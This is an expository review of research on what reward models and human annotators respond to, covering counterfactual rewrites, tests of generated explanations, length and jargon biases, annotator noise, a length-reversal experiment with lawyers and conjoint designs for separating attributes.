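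In one example, two versions of a small reward model both preferred a response that declined to give out private information about a phone number. They had the same architecture but different training data. The older version reversed its preference when GPT-4o made the preferred response less appropriate, sensitive, relevant, assertive or informative. Of these changes, only those to sensitivity and informativeness reversed the newer version's preference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the newer version had a more trustworthy basis for its choice. The original choices could not have revealed this difference because they were the same.

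The method also found undesirable preferences. The newer version correctly favoured a response that avoided a question about betting on dog fights, but scored it higher still when GPT-4o rewrote it to be disrespectful to the user.

Whether an edit reverses a reward model's choice depends on the preferred response's lead as well as on the size of the edit's effect. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 0.5 points reverses a lead of 0.3 but not a lead of 2. Changing an attribute can therefore have the same effect on scores in two datasets but reverse far more choices in one of them. Jiang and colleagues found edits that reversed the choice both by worsening the preferred response and by improving the rejected one for 80 per cent of the pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, but for 33 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Larger leads may explain part of this difference, because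 they had selected HelpSteer2 pairs in which one response was better on all five rating scales. The much longer responses in HelpSteer2 may also have contributed.

### Do explanations survive a test in both directions?

To avoid limiting explanations to a fixed list, *RewardExplainer* trained language models to read two responses and describe, in a short phrase, what the reward model might be rewarding, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." It then tested each explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed both tests.

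| Source of explanations | FsfairX | Skywork-V2 1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 48% | 41% | 43% |

An explanation passes the adding test if the score rises by any amount, and the removing test if it falls by any amount. One explanation was that the reward model favours answers that ask which type of wave the user means. Adding such a question to a poor answer raised its score by 2.47 points, and removing the request from a good answer lowered its score by 0.31. The explanation passed both tests, although the effects differ by a factor of about eight. The rewriter added the question by replacing an irrelevant one about waves on the moon, which could explain part of the larger gain.

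The 36 per cent result is hard to judge without knowing how often a useless explanation would pass both tests. If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, and the two tests were independent, a quarter of useless explanations would pass. *RewardExplainer* does not report a measured chance rate, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

The share of useless explanations that pass both tests could be higher because an explanation passes if editing the low-scoring response raises its score and editing the high-scoring response lowers its score. Almost any edit might improve a very bad answer or damage a very good one. If random edits raised the lower response's score 60 per cent of the time and reduced the higher response's score 65 per cent of the time, 39 per cent of useless explanations would pass both tests, slightly more than GPT-4o achieved.

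The rate could also be lower because some explanations are never properly tested. The procedure skips behaviours that don't distinguish the two responses, and the rewriter can leave a response unedited. If these cases count as failures, they would help explain why GPT-4o's explanations passed the adding test only 46 to 50 per cent of the time and the removing test 44 to 47 per cent. They would also help explain why Jiang and colleagues' attributes did so badly. A broad attribute such as coherence may not differ between two responses, or may be impossible to change with a small edit, even if it affects the reward model's scores.

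Running the same tests with explanations taken from other response pairs would give a chance rate. Until someone does this, the comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages. Qwen3-4B's advantage over GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance. In three separate training runs with RM-Mistral-7B, the advantage was between 5.6 and 6.8 percentage points on matched pairs, and every confidence interval excluded zero.

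The advantage doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen3-4B understands the reward models better. Its training rewarded explanations that had passed these same two tests on other pairs. GPT-5.4-mini made the edits in training, and GPT-5-mini made them in the evaluation. Qwen3-4B may have learned to name behaviours that such models can easily add and remove, including some that also improve the response in other ways when added. Before this stage of training, it did worse than GPT-4o on two of the three reward models and about equally well on the third.

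*RewardExplainer* offers some evidence that its explanations are useful. It used them to create examples in which the worse response had a superficially appealing feature, such as padding or confident wording, and retrained each reward model on a mixture of these examples and ordinary preference pairs. This raised FsfairX's accuracy on a test of such weaknesses from 70.2 to 77.8 per cent. Retraining on the same number of ordinary pairs raised it to 74.8 per cent, so the targeted examples account for about 3 of the 7.6 points. They account for 2.5 points on RM-Mistral-7B and only 0.4 on the Skywork model.

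### The same attribute under different prompts

A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so an attribute's effect can vary between prompts. Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of formatting on Skywork-V2-8B. Only bold text raised the score across 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, but lists also raised the score strongly across 64 requests for instructions on everyday tasks.

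Both results can be correct, because each is an average over different prompts and the effect can vary between prompts. If how-to questions are rare in the broad dataset, even a large effect on them barely changes the average, and taking more prompts from the same dataset would not reveal the effect.

The choice of prompts can also determine whether two reward models seem alike. Jiang and colleagues ranked the 15 attributes by how often worsening them reversed a model's choice, then compared the rankings of the two versions that had judged the phone-number responses. The similarity was 0.71 on HelpSteer2, 0.60 on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and only 0.16 on the harmlessness part, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Only the newer version had been trained on the harmlessness data, but an analyst who tested only ordinary requests for help would have seen little sign of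 that difference.

General descriptions of a reward model can hide such differences. *RewardExplainer* summarises RM-Mistral-7B's preferences in 15 statements, including that the model favours direct answers with little unnecessary commentary and that it sometimes favours extra explanation that adds little information. These two statements would contradict each other if they applied to all responses, but each may be true of different prompts.

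RATE's finding about length has the same limit, since it comes from film reviews and Reddit explanations. A reward model's scores could be unaffected by length in both and still rise with length in answers to medical or legal questions. Analysts who want to predict how a reward model will affect an assistant therefore need to test it on the kinds of prompts the assistant will receive.

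## Finding out what human annotators respond to

Researchers can test a reward model on thousands of rewritten responses in an afternoon, but they have to collect new judgments to find out whether the same changes affect human annotators' preferences.

### Why people are harder to study

New human judgments are expensive. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 evaluations of legal work from 51 lawyers, who spent 242 hours on them. The researchers value this time at $48,500, although some lawyers worked unpaid. By comparison, Reber and colleagues' rewrites cost about $60.

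People's judgments are also noisy. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Their judgments matched the dataset's original labels 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agreement among the three was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

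Noise makes effects look smaller and makes them harder to detect. Suppose that attentive readers choose an altered response 60 per cent of the time, but a third of all judgments are effectively guesses. The observed rate falls to 57 per cent. Researchers then need about 440 judgments, instead of 200, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the preference.

Some disagreement reflects real differences between people. Using the PRISM dataset, Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each participant's ratings rose with the length of the answer. The average was 0.23 on their scale, with a standard deviation between participants of 0.17. If these values follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of participants tend to give longer answers lower ratings. But participants had a median of only six conversations each, too few to identify these people. When they estimated each participant's weights on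 the response features separately from each half of the participant's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

Annotators also don't read everything. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to read them. They skipped more words towards the end of a response, and more in the responses they rejected (22 on average) than in those they chose (16). The interface slowed people down and may have changed how they read. Still, a warning in the last paragraph could affect a reward model, which processes the whole text, but not an annotator who stopped reading before it.

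### When an annotator sees both versions

The obvious experiment is to ask annotators whether a response or its rewrite is better, but the two are nearly identical, so annotators notice whatever differs. If one version contains extra filler, they are in effect deciding whether filler is good. In an ordinary comparison, the filler would be one of many differences, and they might take the longer answer for the more thorough one.

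*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem. The paper proposes it for comparing two language models. Both models answer a user's prompt, but the user receives and rates only one answer, chosen at random. Researchers could do the same with two versions of one answer, so no annotator would see what had changed.

This design needs many more people, because some raters are more generous than others and some questions are easier to answer well. Suppose ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 and the change adds 2 points. With one rating per person, researchers would need about 2,450 people per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

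A compromise is to compare each version with the same third answer, using different annotators for each comparison. If the original beats the third answer 50 per cent of the time and the rewrite beats it 58 per cent, the change raised the win rate by 8 percentage points. Annotators still choose between two answers, which people often find easier than giving a score, but they don't see the original and the rewrite side by side.

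### People and reward models on the same pairs

Measuring an attribute's effect on a reward model is much cheaper than measuring its effect on the people who supplied the training labels, but the two effects may differ. The model may have learned to reward something that merely accompanied what those people liked. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes how a language model's responses could replace people's in an experiment. Its method requires a sample containing both human and model responses, so researchers still have to ask some people.

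Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected both for five attributes: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Following RATE, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to increase one attribute, then rewrite the results to reduce it again. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per attribute, and the majority judgment became the label. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

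| Attribute increased | People chose that version | Reward models chose that version | Pairs on which all three people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | About 90% | About 90% | 42% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less often than people | 22% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 16% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 32% |

The last column follows from the agreement rates the researchers report after removing pairs without a majority winner. People usually rejected the longer version, while the reward models usually preferred it. A developer who used these reward models to study human preferences would therefore have got the direction of the effect wrong.

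The figures for people are less precise than they look. Only 89 length pairs had a majority winner, so the 95 per cent interval for the 33.7 per cent runs from about 24 to 44 per cent. Majority voting also exaggerates mild preferences. If each annotator independently chose the longer version with probability p, the majority would choose it with probability

3p² − 2p³

This equals 0.337 when p is 0.39. A typical annotator may therefore have chosen the longer version about 39 per cent of the time, which is still well below the reward models' 60 per cent.

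People and reward models chose the sycophantic version about equally often, but they disagreed on 40.6 per cent of the pairs. Part of this disagreement must come from noise in the human labels, since the annotators rarely agreed with each other about sycophancy. Three language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version 75 to 85 per cent of the time, much more often than people did.

On the pairs that tested vagueness, the reward models chose the vaguer answer about 61 per cent of the time and disagreed with the human label more than half the time. The questions were about language processing research, so the researchers labelled the pairs themselves. They are experts in the subject, but they also knew what the study was testing.

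The rewrites have weaknesses too. The second rewrite was always the version with less of the attribute, so any polish added or information lost in the second pass affects every comparison in the same direction. For structure, the appendix gives the wrong instruction for the second rewrite. It repeats the sycophancy instruction, which asks GPT-4o to remove agreeable language. This may be only a printing error, but if the researchers used that instruction, it is unclear how the two versions differed in structure.

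### When the labels and the experiment disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one response contained jargon, the label favoured that response 54.4 per cent of the time. In the experiment, people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9 per cent of the time. Someone auditing only the training labels would have concluded that annotators slightly preferred jargon, whereas the experiment found a strong dislike. For structure, the preference was in the same direction in both, but weaker in the labels, at 65.5 per cent.

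Confounding could explain the difference for jargon. In ordinary responses, technical terms often come with expert knowledge, and annotators may choose these responses for the knowledge despite the terms. Rewriting a response to include more jargon doesn't add that knowledge.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating an attribute made it more noticeable. The rewrites may also have used more jargon than ordinary responses do. One rewrite turned a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure into a claim that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". And the experiment used short questions from Chatbot Arena, whereas the training data mixed several datasets. Showing each annotator only one version would test whether noticing the change matters, and using milder rewrites would test whether the amount of jargon matters.

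The researchers then retrained the reward models to stop favouring these attributes. After training aimed at length, the models chose the longer version 15 percentage points less often, which brought their average closer to people's. Their disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so we can't tell whether retraining made the models agree with people more often.

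### Reversing which answer is longer

JudgmentBench shows how an experiment can supply the comparisons that a dataset lacks. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. They set the level by asking for different degrees of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

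The lawyers chose the higher-quality answer in 66.9 per cent of comparisons. But the higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of all comparisons, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. So only about 11 of the 1,530 comparisons could help separate a preference for quality from a preference for length.

Larger differences in length did not produce stronger preferences. Lawyers chose the better answer 64, 67, 71 and 66 per cent of the time, from the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length to the quarter with the largest. Length could still have mattered, because lawyers may have favoured the longer answer without caring how much longer it was.

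Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer and had the same model write a new version of the weaker one, with a target length of

2 × (length of excellent answer) − (length of original weaker answer)

If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 500, the new version of the weaker answer would have about 1,500. The difference would still be about 500 words, but the weaker answer would now be longer. Twelve of the original annotators made 300 judgments on altered versions of pairs they had judged before.

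| Comparison | Judgments | Chose excellent when it was longer | Chose excellent when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent or intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent or good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall fall was 26.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 11.3 to 41.1. To estimate how much of the original preference came from length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Let L be the contribution of length and Q the contribution of everything else:

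Before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

After: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66 per cent of the original 20.3-point advantage. The interval for this share is wide, from about 44 to 94 per cent.

The calculation requires Q to stay the same, but a model asked for 1,500 words instead of 500 may add useful legal analysis. Suppose the added analysis alone accounted for 10 points of the excellent answer's fall. Length would then explain only 16.7 points, which makes L about 8.3 and reduces its share of the original advantage to 41 per cent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate a bias towards length from a preference for what the extra words contain. It measures the total effect of requesting a longer answer, as Hu and colleagues did when they asked GPT-4 for different numbers of words.

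The sample is also small, since fewer than a quarter of the original 51 lawyers returned, and the intervals don't allow for similarities between judgments of the same task. The lawyers had seen the excellent answers before, and no comparison group judged the original pairs again. Even so, a fall of this size is good evidence that the original judgments were not simply a measure of the quality the researchers had tried to create.

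### Cues and perceived attributes

The PRISM study covers far more people, but it relies on existing ratings. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 participants. They compared responses to the same prompt and accounted for which model wrote each one, where it appeared on the screen and eleven other features of the text. A response one standard deviation longer than another received 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale. Similarity to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points, lists and headings with 1.93 more, and refusal language with 2.14 fewer.

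Later in each conversation, participants compared two responses from the same model, and the figure for length fell to 1.84. Differences in quality between models therefore can't explain the remaining association with length. They may not explain the fall either, because the main analysis had already adjusted for each model's average. Two responses from one model may differ less in length, so a standard deviation would be fewer words, which could lower the figure.

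The regression does not directly measure how much correct information a response contains, so length may be a proxy for information that participants valued. The association between length and preference therefore does not show how padding a response would affect preferences.

Length could also affect ratings by changing what people perceive. In psychology's lens model of judgment, people use visible cues to infer qualities they can't observe directly, such as informativeness. Someone who sees a long answer about storing basil may assume it is informative before checking the instructions. Chen and colleagues found small associations between such cues and perceived helpfulness, which was higher for responses with more lists and headings and lower for those with more refusal language.

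This complicates the question of whether people care about length or information. Let D be the actual detail in a response and L its length, and suppose that a person's perception of how informative it is, P, is

P = 0.6D + 0.4L

If the person's rating equals perceived informativeness, P, padding the response by one unit raises the rating by 0.4. But a regression that controls for P gives length a coefficient of zero, because length affects the rating only through P. The person would truthfully say that they care only about information, even though filler raises their rating.

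To test for this, researchers could pad responses without adding information and ask one group of people how informative the responses are. A different group should judge which responses they prefer, because people may rate a response as more informative when they already prefer it (a halo effect).

### Why not ask people for their reasons?

Annotators can explain their choices, which reward models can't do reliably. But people may not know what influenced them. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this by secretly swapping responses after annotators had chosen between them. Each of the 50 participants had four swaps, and 39 participants reported none of them.

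Some participants then justified the response they had rejected, citing details from it. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it without noticing the swap, or noticed and said nothing. People can evidently give a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make, but this doesn't show that their reasons are usually wrong when nobody has swapped the responses.

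In PRISM, participants rated how much each of seven attributes had mattered to their choice. These ratings had a standardised association of 0.55 with how well participants thought the response did on the same attribute, but only 0.03 with the measured feature meant to represent that attribute and 0.045 with length. A participant who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be describing a real perception, but we can't tell from the statement whether facts, length or headings produced it.

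The answer options in a question can also hide the cause of a preference. De Langis and colleagues let annotators choose from "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" and "other" as reasons for their preference. Someone swayed by bold text could only choose "other" or a listed reason that sounded better.

Specific comments can still be informative. Chen and colleagues searched participants' written feedback for requests for shorter or longer answers. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when rating later ones. Participants' general priorities, such as how much they valued factuality relative to creativity, did not predict this weight. The reasons annotators give are therefore a good source of hypotheses, and a request about something visible, such as length, seems to be a better guide to what they respond to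 than a broad value.

### Varying several attributes independently

Political scientists have a similar problem when they study why voters prefer one candidate to another, because candidates differ in many ways at once. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, explain that ordinary survey experiments can't show which part of a complex description influenced people's responses. They recommend conjoint experiments, which market researchers already used. In a typical version, people choose between two candidate profiles, and a computer randomly sets each candidate's age, party, occupation and other attributes.

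Applied to AI responses, the procedure would be:

1. Choose the attributes, such as detail, length, lists and tone, and define the versions of each.
2. For every response, draw a value for each attribute independently. One response might be long, vague, friendly and without lists.
3. Write the responses and check that they have the assigned attributes.
4. Show people random pairs of responses to the same prompt and record their choices.

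The usual result is the average marginal component effect. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defines it as the average change in the probability of choosing a candidate if one attribute changed. For length, it is

Effect of length = win rate of long responses − win rate of short responses

This raw comparison would be misleading in an ordinary dataset, but it works here because random assignment makes length unrelated, on average, to the other assigned attributes. The analyst therefore doesn't need an accurate measure of detail to avoid omitted-variable bias.

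Each judgment also provides evidence about every attribute. Because the responses differ in several ways, annotators are less likely to guess which attribute the researchers are studying than when they see two versions of one answer.

Varying attributes independently produces some unnatural combinations. A long answer without much detail has to contain filler, and a seven-word answer can't have three headings. If researchers leave out impossible combinations, the attributes are no longer fully independent, and the researchers have to compare responses only within the remaining combinations. If they keep every combination that someone can write, annotators may see answers that no assistant would normally give.

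Such answers can change the result. Suppose that four kinds of response have these win rates against the same set of rivals:

| | Short | Long | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Detailed | 60% | 70% | +10 points |

If the effect of length is +10 points for detailed responses and −10 points for vague ones, the average effect is zero in an experiment where half of the responses are vague. If 80 per cent of an assistant's actual responses are detailed, the relevant average is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or +6 points. The experiment's average is correct for its own mixture of responses, but a developer needs the average for the responses that users will see. The developer could calculate it if researchers reported the effect separately for vague and detailed responses.

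Attributes are also harder to assign at random in text. A computer can change a candidate's age in a table without changing anything else, but a person or a language model has to write a longer answer, and the model may also add facts or correct errors. Random assignment still lets researchers measure the effect of the instruction to write a longer answer, but to attribute that effect to length alone, they have to check that the other attributes stayed as assigned.

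Chen and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind as a follow-up to their PRISM study. A small version for the legal tasks in JudgmentBench would use excellent and intermediate answers, each in a short and a long form, so that lawyers could compare answers of different quality at the same length. Yang and colleagues' calculation implies that lawyers would choose the excellent answer about 59 per cent of the time in these comparisons, which would test that prediction directly.
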